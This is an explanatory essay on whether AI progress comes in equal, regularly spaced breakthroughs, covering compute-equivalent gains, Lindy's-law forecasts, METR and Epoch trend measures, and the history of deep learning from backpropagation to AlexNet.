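# Whether Past AI Breakthroughs Imply a Steady Series of Equal Performance Gains

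## What a steady series of equal gains would mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It has dominated the field since about 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, beat every rival in an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Other new methods followed, and some forecasters see a pattern in which researchers find a similarly important method every few years and each one multiplies the performance of AI systems by about the same factor. This view, the steady-series claim, contains several separate claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

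### The methods in question

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically, example after example, until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

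People arguing about AI progress often cite two network designs for text, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory) processes a passage one word at a time and keeps a running record of earlier words. The Transformer, which appeared in 2017, relates the words directly to one another, so a computer can process the whole passage at once during training. It replaced the LSTM and became the basis of large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, are language models further trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts both the switch to Transformers and the arrival of reasoning models as software progress, meaning better algorithms or data that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute.

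A breakthrough is a new method that raises performance far more than the usual yearly improvement, so counting breakthroughs requires a numerical threshold for "far more". Suppose five new methods multiply performance by 2, 3, 5, 30 and 60. With a threshold of 10, there are two breakthroughs, which differ in size by a factor of two. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 gives four breakthroughs, which arrive twice as often and differ in size by up to a factor of 20.

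### The formula and what it takes for granted

Let P0 be performance at the start and m the factor by which each breakthrough multiplies it. After n breakthroughs, performance is

P = P0 × m^n

Let r be the arrival rate, the expected number of breakthroughs per year. Performance then grows by a factor of m^r each year. If each breakthrough multiplies performance by ten and one comes every five years, m is 10, r is 0.2, and the yearly factor is 10^0.2, or about 1.58. At that rate, performance grows about 58 percent a year, doubles roughly every eighteen months, and increases a hundredfold per decade.

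The arrival rate is an average, so breakthroughs can be unevenly spaced even if the rate is steady. If they arrive at random at a rate of 0.2 a year, about one decade in seven will pass without any.

A hundredfold gain every ten years produces the same 1.58 a year, and so does a gain of about 2.5 times every two years. A growth rate alone is not enough to determine how large the steps were, or whether there were distinct steps at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the possible effects of very rapid AI progress, reports that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by roughly a factor of three per year. A tenfold breakthrough every 25 months would produce that trend, but so would a twofold improvement every seven and a half months, or continuous small refinements with no breakthrough.

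In practice, routine refinement always adds small gains alongside the breakthroughs. If it adds 20 percent a year, and a tenfold breakthrough every five years averages out to growth of 1.58 times a year, total growth is 1.2 × 1.58, or about 1.9 times a year. A forecaster who credits all of that growth to breakthroughs will overstate either their size or their frequency.

The exponent also assumes that gains multiply, but they may overlap, since two methods can fix the same weakness. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked this for a set of language model improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9.

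### Three claims in one

The steady-series claim holds that breakthroughs will continue, that they arrive at a steady rate, and that each multiplies performance by the same factor. An invented measure of performance, starting at 1, shows how some of these can be true without the others.

| Case | Breakthroughs in the first 15 years | Performance at year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady series | Tenfold in years 5, 10 and 15 | 1,000 |
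| Series ends | Tenfold in years 5 and 10, then none ever again | 100 |
| Rate falls | Tenfold in years 5 and 15, with longer gaps to come | 100 |
| Multiples shrink | Tenfold in year 5, fivefold in year 10, twofold in year 15 | 100 |

The series could end even though breakthroughs had come at a steady rate and multiplied performance by the same amount each time. The rate could instead fall while breakthroughs stayed equal in size, or breakthroughs could keep arriving on schedule but each multiply performance by less than the one before. All of these cases reach the same figure at year 15, so an observer with only that figure could not tell which part of the claim had failed, though the next fifteen years would look very different in each case.

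"More breakthroughs will come" is the easiest of the three claims to defend, but the least useful to a forecaster because it gives no date or size. Much of the steady-series claim's appeal comes from people switching between it and this weaker claim without noticing.

### Why performance needs a unit

The formula multiplies P repeatedly, but many familiar scores have a maximum that limits how many times they can grow this way. A program that answers 20 percent of questions correctly can double its score twice, to 80 percent, but not a third time, however good the next method is.

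Measuring progress by the share of errors removed, instead of by correct answers, avoids the ceiling but changes which gains look equal. Halving the error rate adds twenty points to the score if the rate starts at 40 percent, but only one point if it starts at 2 percent. Similarly, a ten-point gain removes a fifth of the errors when the score rises from 50 to 60 percent, and two thirds of them when it rises from 85 to 95. Neither measure is objectively the right one for deciding whether two gains are equal.

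How far AlexNet's 2012 result was ahead of the existing trend depends on the measure used. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, put the lead at three years of earlier progress using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal. It considered the last two more plausible because cutting an error rate from 50 percent to 49 is probably easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1.

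Comparing results from different tests is harder still. The scores alone don't show how ten points on a mathematics test compare with ten points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted both into training compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match it. In the procedure Davidson and colleagues set out, researchers train a model with the old method, making the best use of a compute budget C, and record its performance. They then train another model with the new method and the same compute, and estimate C', the compute the old method would need to match the new model's performance. The gain is C'/C.

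Suppose the old method scores 60 on a test after 10^20 operations, and the new method scores 70 after the same number. If the old method would need 8 × 10^20 operations to score 70, the compute-equivalent gain is 8. This gain is a multiple with no upper limit, so it can be used in the formula, unlike a test score. A gain of 8 doesn't mean that the new model is eight times as useful. If the old method keeps adding ten points for every eightfold increase in compute, a second breakthrough with a gain of 8 raises the score from 70 to 80, so equal multiples in compute produce equal additions to the score.

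A method can also help much more with some tasks than with others. Teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic but does little for translation, whereas more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues offer the measure as a rough guide to an advance's importance.

A more important complication for the steady-series claim is that the gain may depend on how much compute the developer starts with. On a graph of capability against training compute, the simplest kind of improvement shifts the whole curve to the left by a fixed factor. But as Epoch AI explains, a new method can also make the curve steeper, so that the distance between old and new widens as budgets grow. Such an advance is scale-dependent. Suppose the method in the example above has a gain of 8 at 10^20 operations and 80 at 10^23. No single value of m in the formula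 can describe it. If developers raise their budgets every year, the measured advantage over the old method will climb from 8 towards 80 even if nobody invents anything further. On a graph plotted by date, one breakthrough and a growing budget can look like a steady series of breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute for this reason.

### Discontinuities and base rates

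Compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an advance, but not whether the advance was abrupt by the standards of its field. Abruptness can be measured in years of past progress. A discontinuity is a sudden jump above a past trend, and its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a hypothetical example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of ten to a hundred years moderate and longer ones large.

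The result depends on the shape of the earlier trend. If the same metric had been growing exponentially, by a third of a percent a year, the jump would equal about 81 years of progress instead of 95. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgment but favors exponential growth in ambiguous cases. It also subtracts the time since the last data point, so a metric that stalls for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a day counts as having no discontinuity.

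Because of that subtraction, a perfectly steady series of large breakthroughs could contain no large discontinuities, so a search that finds none would not count against the steady-series claim. In a field whose long-run pace is tenfold improvement every five years, a tenfold breakthrough after five flat years returns performance to its trend, and the discontinuity is zero. In a field that had been improving by 10 percent a year, the same breakthrough delivers about 24 years of progress in one step.

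Forecasters often start estimating the likelihood of a jump with a base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in a set of comparable cases. If three out of fifty comparable technologies had made a large jump, the base rate would be 6 percent. Most of the disagreement is about which technologies count as comparable.

### Three views, and what depends on them

One view is that breakthroughs will keep arriving at roughly their past pace. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay aimed at people who think AI is far from dangerous because it needs a new approach, puts a 25 percent chance on an advance as important as the large language model within three years. This estimate concerns when such an advance might arrive, and doesn't depend on it multiplying performance by as much as the last one did.

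On the opposing view, deep learning was close to a single event that took decades to prepare. It became possible when researchers combined long-standing work on neural networks with a very large set of labelled images and chips fast enough to train on it, the combination that Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes. One such combination gives little reason to expect another on a regular schedule.

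Others expect a sudden jump from an idea that most of the field neglects or hasn't found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that a fairly simple learning method, far more powerful than language models, remains undiscovered. He thinks getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything) would take very little further research.

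These views lead to very different forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do broadly the same range of intellectual work as people. Suppose AGI required a thousandfold improvement on some measure. With a tenfold breakthrough every five years, it would take fifteen years. If the gaps doubled each time, from five years to ten to twenty, it would take thirty-five. If instead each multiple were half the one before, the total improvement would peak at a little over 150 times, and AGI would never arrive. And if Byrnes is right, a single discovery could produce the whole improvement in almost any year, without any earlier trend from which to predict it.

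Actual forecasts rely on the same assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines growth of about 4.5 times a year in training compute with its threefold yearly gain from algorithms to get more than tenfold yearly growth in "effective" compute. Anyone who extends that line assumes that algorithmic gains will continue at the same rate, whatever produced them. A forecaster in the 2022 discussion *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI* made this dependence explicit, treating the absence of any "transformer-level paradigm shift" over the previous year as the most important news from deep learning.

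The size of the steps in AI progress matters regardless of when AGI arrives. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that a large jump would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage, and more likely that a single decision to deploy a system would determine much of what follows. If progress is smooth, each new system is only slightly better than the one it replaces, and rivals already have something close to it.

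## The case that breakthroughs will keep arriving

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, assumes for the sake of argument that today's language models won't become AGI. He then asks how long the missing idea would take to arrive. He thinks there is a one in four chance of getting it within about five years, even if it had to be as important as deep learning.

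### The road to today's models

Alexander lists six landmarks:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multilayer perceptron, a network with extra layers of units between input and output
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the Transformer and the large language model
- 2022: chatbots, which developers trained using people's ratings of their answers
- 2024: reasoning models

He treats the list as a family tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, and a broader group of systems shares a much older one, the multilayer perceptron. A forecaster has to ask how far back AGI would branch off from language models.

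Alexander doubts that it would be very far. The human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, so AGI will probably use neural networks too, and deep learning looks like a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. Two well-known critics of language models partly agree. By Alexander's account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without being a language model, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The missing advance would then be about as big as the Transformer, or at most as big as deep learning, and researchers have produced both within the past two decades.

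The gaps between the dated landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. The apparent strong acceleration may partly reflect how the list was made, since anyone who lists the steps towards today's models will remember the recent ones in more detail, and chatbots may be a smaller step than deep learning was. Alexander's forecast uses only the time since the last advance of a given size, not an arrival rate calculated from these gaps.

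### Forecasting from the time since the last one

He applies Lindy's law, under which a process will probably last about as long again as it already has, if nothing else is known about it. Another essay on the same blog, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, explains the law with geysers. A visitor who learns from a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to see an eruption in the next hour, because that would mean arriving at the very end of an enormous cycle. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another one soon is quite likely.

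To derive the rule, let T be the whole gap between two events and t0 the part of it that has already passed. A visitor who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in the gap, so the fraction t0/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The visitor will wait longer than a further time t if T is greater than t0 + t, which means that the fraction is below t0/(t0 + t). The chance of this is

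P(wait > t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

Setting the chance to one half gives the median wait, t = t0. Setting it to three quarters gives the 25th percentile, t = t0/3, and setting it to one quarter gives the 75th percentile, t = 3 × t0. At the second geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86 percent.

Alexander applies the rule to the Transformer and to deep learning. The table extends it to three other landmarks on his list, counting from 2026.

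| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| The Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multilayer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

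His figures of three and five years are therefore right, with a little rounding. Dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 instead of 2010 would change 5.3 years to 4.7, which makes no practical difference. But the right-hand column matters as much as the one he stresses, because anyone who accepts a one in four chance of another Transformer within three years must also accept a one in four chance of waiting more than 27.

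As a rough historical check, the rule can be applied to 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron. It would have given the same three-year figure for the next comparable advance, but the next landmark on Alexander's list came 34 years later. The rule gives a wait that long about a 21 percent chance, so the long wait isn't a failure of the rule, but it shows how little the rule narrows down when the next advance will come.

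The derivation assumes that the forecaster makes the forecast at a random moment in the gap between events, that another event will come, and that nothing else is known about the process. The first assumption can easily fail, because people tend to write about new paradigms when a field seems stuck or just after one has appeared.

Lindy's law also conflicts with the idea of a steady arrival rate. If breakthroughs came at random at a known rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of one next year would be the same however long ago the last one was. Under Lindy's law, the chance of another Transformer in the next year is 10 percent now, but would fall to about 5 percent after nine more years without one. Alexander's forecast therefore supports the claim that more breakthroughs will come, and roughly when, but not the claim that they come at a constant rate.

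### Reasons to expect a shorter wait

Alexander treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next breakthrough because he knows more about AI than a passing visitor knows about a geyser. For example, he knows that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace for science. The easiest discoveries tend to come first, so later ones take more work, but fields also tend to attract more people. He thinks these effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays about the same.

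The cancellation lasts only as long as the research workforce keeps growing. If each breakthrough takes twice as much research effort as the last, the workforce has to double each time to keep the gaps between breakthroughs equal. Once it stops growing, each gap is twice as long as the one before. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling for long, which is why Alexander puts weight on AI systems joining the workforce.

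AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have started to do some of the research at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026), published by the company, reports that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Some of that rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Even so, researchers on the main training run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said their main idea worked well only after the agent suggested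 a change. Researchers on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

The evidence that AI speeds up the testing of ideas is much stronger than the evidence that it comes up with them. Faster testing could still make breakthroughs arrive much sooner if researchers have more ideas than they have time to try.

The second point in Alexander's favor is hardware. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up. For a method invented in 2030, the data centers would already be built. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Existing data centers would help less if the new method ran badly on chips designed for the current one,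 or if it needed data that nobody has collected. Someone would also still have to come up with the method, since hardware shortens only the time from idea to effect.

Alexander's last argument is that laboratories already have unused proposals for new paradigms. While language models keep improving with scale, a leading laboratory has little reason to risk its budget on something else. He expects that if scaling stopped working, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying one proposal after another until something worked, and progress would then resume where it had stopped.

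This is a plausible account of incentives, but it assumes that at least one of the proposals works, which nobody can know before the methods have been tried at scale. It also fits poorly with his use of Lindy's law. If laboratories adopt new paradigms when they need them, the nine years since the Transformer mostly reflect how well it has worked, and are a poor guide to how long a serious search for a new paradigm would take.

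### Stacking S-curves

A technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits, forming an S-curve on a graph. Critics of AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counters with the airspeed record, which kept rising through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, because a better technology replaced each one that reached its limits.

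Several S-curves can combine into a steady exponential. Suppose each new method multiplies performance by ten over six years, by a factor of 1.8 in the first two, 3.2 in the next two and 1.8 in the last two. If a new method starts every four years, just as the previous one is slowing down, the two overlapping gains of 1.8 multiply to about 3.2, so performance rises about 3.2-fold every two years.

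| Years | First method | Second method | Third method | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.8 | | | 1.8 |
| 3–4 | 3.2 | | | 3.2 |
| 5–6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | | 3.2 |
| 7–8 | | 3.2 | | 3.2 |
| 9–10 | | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

After the first two years, total growth stays constant, even though every method in the table speeds up and slows down. This depends on when each method arrives. If the third method came two years late, growth would fall to 1.8 for two periods in a row before recovering.

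A series of breakthroughs can also end, as it did with airspeed. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since. AI companies currently have enough money and reason to fund the search for the next breakthrough.

### The record so far

Two measures of overall AI progress look smooth. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. By June 2026, thirteen models had set or raised the record. The first increase, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1, was six points, and no later increase was much more than three.

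In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The trend line through earlier models would have reached only about 168 by then. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend, at the edge of the range where Epoch AI expected 90% of such results to fall. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

The other measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. To estimate it, researchers time experts on a large set of mostly software tasks, then fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability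 to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and the second by ten. Progress has been "smooth" in the sense that it has followed a straight line on a logarithmic graph for years at a time, though the line has since become much steeper.

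The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although some are based on very few attempts. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

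The two measures also agree fairly well. Ramez Naam calculates that each five-point gain on the Epoch index has corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent reliability. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that both measures give a misleading picture of ordinary work. On real tasks inside AI companies, he finds that agents succeed 80 percent of the time when the task would take a human about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. Those tasks are less than a thirtieth as long as the index would suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. The record of smooth progress is strongest for well-defined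 tasks with answers that a computer can check.

### One line, many possible causes

A growth rate doesn't show the size or timing of the individual advances that produced it, and even a large advance can be hard to see amid growth in computing. At 4.5 times a year, training compute grows about 1,800-fold in five years. A breakthrough worth another factor of ten adds about a third to that rise on a logarithmic scale. The five-year total is the same whether the breakthrough came in the first year or the fourth, provided it has taken full effect by the end. If developers adopt it gradually, the trend line may hardly bend.

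The straight-line trend since 2024 may owe more to one advance than to a series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

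If that is right, a change of method in 2024 altered the slope for at least two years. It was arguably several changes, because within the same few months developers began to give models more compute when answering, train them with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and have them write out longer reasoning. The speed-up might also be temporary. A company can increase spending on a new stage of training much faster than its total budget while that stage is small, but not once it takes up most of the budget.

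Anthropic's recent progress raises the same difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models shows a faster rate instead of a single jump. METR's best guess is that AI help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for METR's conclusion, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. If METR is right, though,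 one of the fastest stretches of progress on record came mainly from faster research, without a new paradigm.

Gary Marcus points out that time horizons don't show how developers achieved the gains. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also credits much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the model, such as tools that run and check its code. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, so a gain of 14 points in one year need not be the same improvement as a gain of 14 points in the next.

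Alexander's argument can still hold despite all of this because he doesn't claim that breakthroughs are equal in size. He expects the next paradigm to start where language models stop and to continue at the same overall rate. That could happen through a modest new method with a lot of extra computing or a larger advance with less.

### Research in phases

Ilya Sutskever also expects new ideas, but he thinks they come in phases. He co-authored the AlexNet paper, was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He expected another age of research from 2026. He thought training models on a hundred times more compute would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do.

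If he is right, a forecaster who used the average rate from 2012 to 2025 would expect too many new ideas during an age of scaling and too few during an age of research. A breakthrough in 2026 would then be more likely than the average suggests.

Alexander's landmarks don't fit neatly into these ages, because only the Transformer dates from the research years, while chatbots and reasoning models both appeared during the years of scaling. Sutskever could reply that those two were ways of getting more out of large models and that the Transformer was a deeper change, so the answer again depends on how big an advance must be to count. The Epoch index kept rising through 2026 and ended the year above its trend, but that could have happened either because laboratories found important new ideas or because they got more out of the old ones.

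## The case that deep learning was one event, decades in the making

Deep learning is one of six landmarks on Alexander's list. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, thinks it doesn't belong to a regular series. In his 2017 MIT Technology Review essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he complained that many people expected AI performance to keep rising "by equal multiples on a regular basis". He wrote that deep learning's success "was 30 years in the making, and it was an isolated event".

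The argument is that the main ideas in deep learning were old but couldn't achieve much until computers and datasets had grown enormously. Decades of accumulated progress then appeared within a few years, so the speed of those years is poor evidence of how often anything similar will happen. The history in this argument is well supported, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

### How old the ideas were

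Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943. Today's networks still use a version that Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, dates to 1960. Early networks connected their inputs directly to their outputs, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could compute only very simple functions. In theory, adding layers in between would remove this limit, but nobody knew how to train the resulting networks.

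David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the solution, backpropagation, in 1986, though others had found the basic idea before them. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the network's error, starting at the output and moving backwards. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a first weight of 2 and then by a second weight of 3. An input of 1 gives 6, but the right answer is 5. Adding 1 to the second weight would raise the output by 2, while adding 1 to the first would raise it by 3, because that change is multiplied by the second weight. Training therefore lowers each weight slightly, in proportion to its effect, for example to 1.97 and 2.98. The output falls to about 5.87, and further rounds bring it closer to 5. In a deep network, the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it, so every weight can be adjusted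 after a single backward pass.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image. Banks were using LeCun's technology by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10 percent of checks deposited in the United States. AlexNet was also a convolutional network. According to Understanding AI, a network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

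In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 network to measure how much the ideas had changed. The original took three days on a workstation to learn from 7,291 tiny images of digits. His laptop took about 90 seconds. He then added techniques developed since 1989, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Separately, he trained the old design on about seven times as many images.

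| Version of the 1989 network | Errors on new images |
|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 4.1% |
| With later techniques | 1.6% |
| With seven times the data | 2.7% |
| With both | 1.25% |

The later techniques removed about 60 percent of the errors, a large share for ideas that proponents of the one-event view tend to pass over. AlexNet used some of these techniques too, including dropout. The experiment can't show how much new ideas contributed in 2012, because reading digits is a small problem and Karpathy notes that several other inventions from those 33 years only help in much larger networks. But the overall design had barely changed. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy judges that AlexNet's structure and training method would have been "extremely recognizable" to LeCun in 1989.

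### The wait for computers and data

As an undergraduate in 1990, Jeff Dean, who later led Google's AI research, wrote his thesis on training a neural network with many processors at once. He was convinced that 64 processors instead of one would let networks solve more interesting problems. As he recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, the networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of 1990. Computers that powerful started to appear around 2008.

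Dean credits Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to hold twice as many components every year or two, but that can't be the whole explanation. A millionfold increase in eighteen years requires a doubling every eleven months, whereas chips that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have become only about 4,000 times faster. Graphics chips, which perform many simple calculations at once, made up much of the difference. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used one in 2004 to run a neural network nearly 20 times faster, and Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times in 2008. Multiplying 4,000 by 72.6 gives about 300,000, and researchers could get the rest by using several chips together.

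Dean's figure of a million is a rough estimate made with hindsight, and it applies to hard problems. LeCun's check reader was useful on the computers of the 1990s, but similar networks did poorly when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images.

Large networks also needed far more training examples. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, had already assembled a set of 9,000 labelled images. Her next set, ImageNet, had 14 million. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that student workers would need more than 18 years to label enough images, but Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. ImageNet came out in 2009. By then Nvidia had released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Hinton's group was already using it to train a network to recognize speech.

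Everything AlexNet needed was therefore available by about 2009, 23 years after the backpropagation paper and only three years before AlexNet won. So more enthusiasm for neural networks could hardly have produced the result decades earlier. Karpathy asked what could have brought AlexNet about ten years earlier and found it hard to name any single thing. He gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and cheaper, enlarged hard drives, and built the image search and labelling services that ImageNet depended on.

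Some of the accumulated progress produced results before 2012, however. Neural networks were reading checks in the 1990s, the speech results came in 2009, and networks trained on graphics chips had begun to win smaller image-recognition contests before AlexNet convinced the rest of the field in 2012.

### From slow preparation to a sudden rise

A simple model shows how slow progress can become visible all at once. Suppose the standard method in a field improves by 10 percent a year. A rival method starts at a thousandth of its performance but doubles every year as computers get faster. The rival catches up after about eleven and a half years, and until then anyone who follows only the field's best results sees steady 10 percent growth. If researchers first try the rival on a serious problem three years after that, the best result jumps about sixfold.

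The size of the jump depends on the two growth rates and on how late researchers switched methods. It isn't evidence about whether a third method is coming. After the switch, the field's best results double every year without any further breakthrough.

Brooks accepts that research from the "backwaters" may suddenly improve many applications in more isolated events, but he argues that no law determines how often they happen. In the longer original version of his essay, he contrasts this with Moore's law, which had a physical basis that he thinks new ideas in AI lack. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a charge from no charge, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons without changing the answer, until there were too few left.

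The argument so far shows that deep learning took a long time to prepare. Brooks also needs it to be rare, and long preparation doesn't make an event rare. If every large advance takes 30 years to prepare, advances can still arrive every five years, as long as about six are in preparation at any time. A long wait for missing parts isn't unusual either. A reader who replied to Karpathy gave the example of James Watt, who struggled to make his improved steam engine work reliably until John Wilkinson's method of boring cannon produced cylinders that fitted their pistons.

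The chance of similar breakthroughs depends on whether other ideas in AI are as well developed as deep learning was, and on what they still need. If several need more computing power, growth in computing could make them work in quick succession. If deep learning was the only approach that kept improving as computers did, it might well have been the only breakthrough of its kind. We can't tell which is true from the history of deep learning, because it covers only the idea that succeeded.

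Brooks himself soon made a forecast that assumes some regularity. On January 1, 2018, he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it probably existed already. Six years later he declared the prediction correct. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes his explanation that "it always happens that way" and that he had simply worked out the usual time scales, though he admitted to some luck with the dates.

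Brooks's two statements are probably about advances of different sizes. Otherwise, a regular supply of new ideas would be hard to reconcile with an isolated event and no law. The earlier "next big things" he lists in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* include heuristic search, constraint programming, Bayesian inference and, on three separate occasions, neural networks. These were the most fashionable topics of their day, but it takes much less for a topic to become fashionable than to transform performance across the field. Brooks can consistently believe that new ideas come along fairly regularly and that very few have an effect as large as deep learning's.

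### One breakthrough with many applications

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, put the claim more strongly than Brooks did. At a Quartz event in October 2018, he said AI had produced only one breakthrough, deep learning. In his view, systems that diagnosed cancer or beat people at Go were "mere applications" of it. He told the audience not to expect "a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries".

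Lee's two categories don't cover better methods that still use deep learning. Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer let developers train much larger models, but it wasn't a new application, since both can translate text. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, fits the categories badly, because it combined neural networks with techniques for searching through possible moves that researchers had been developing for decades.

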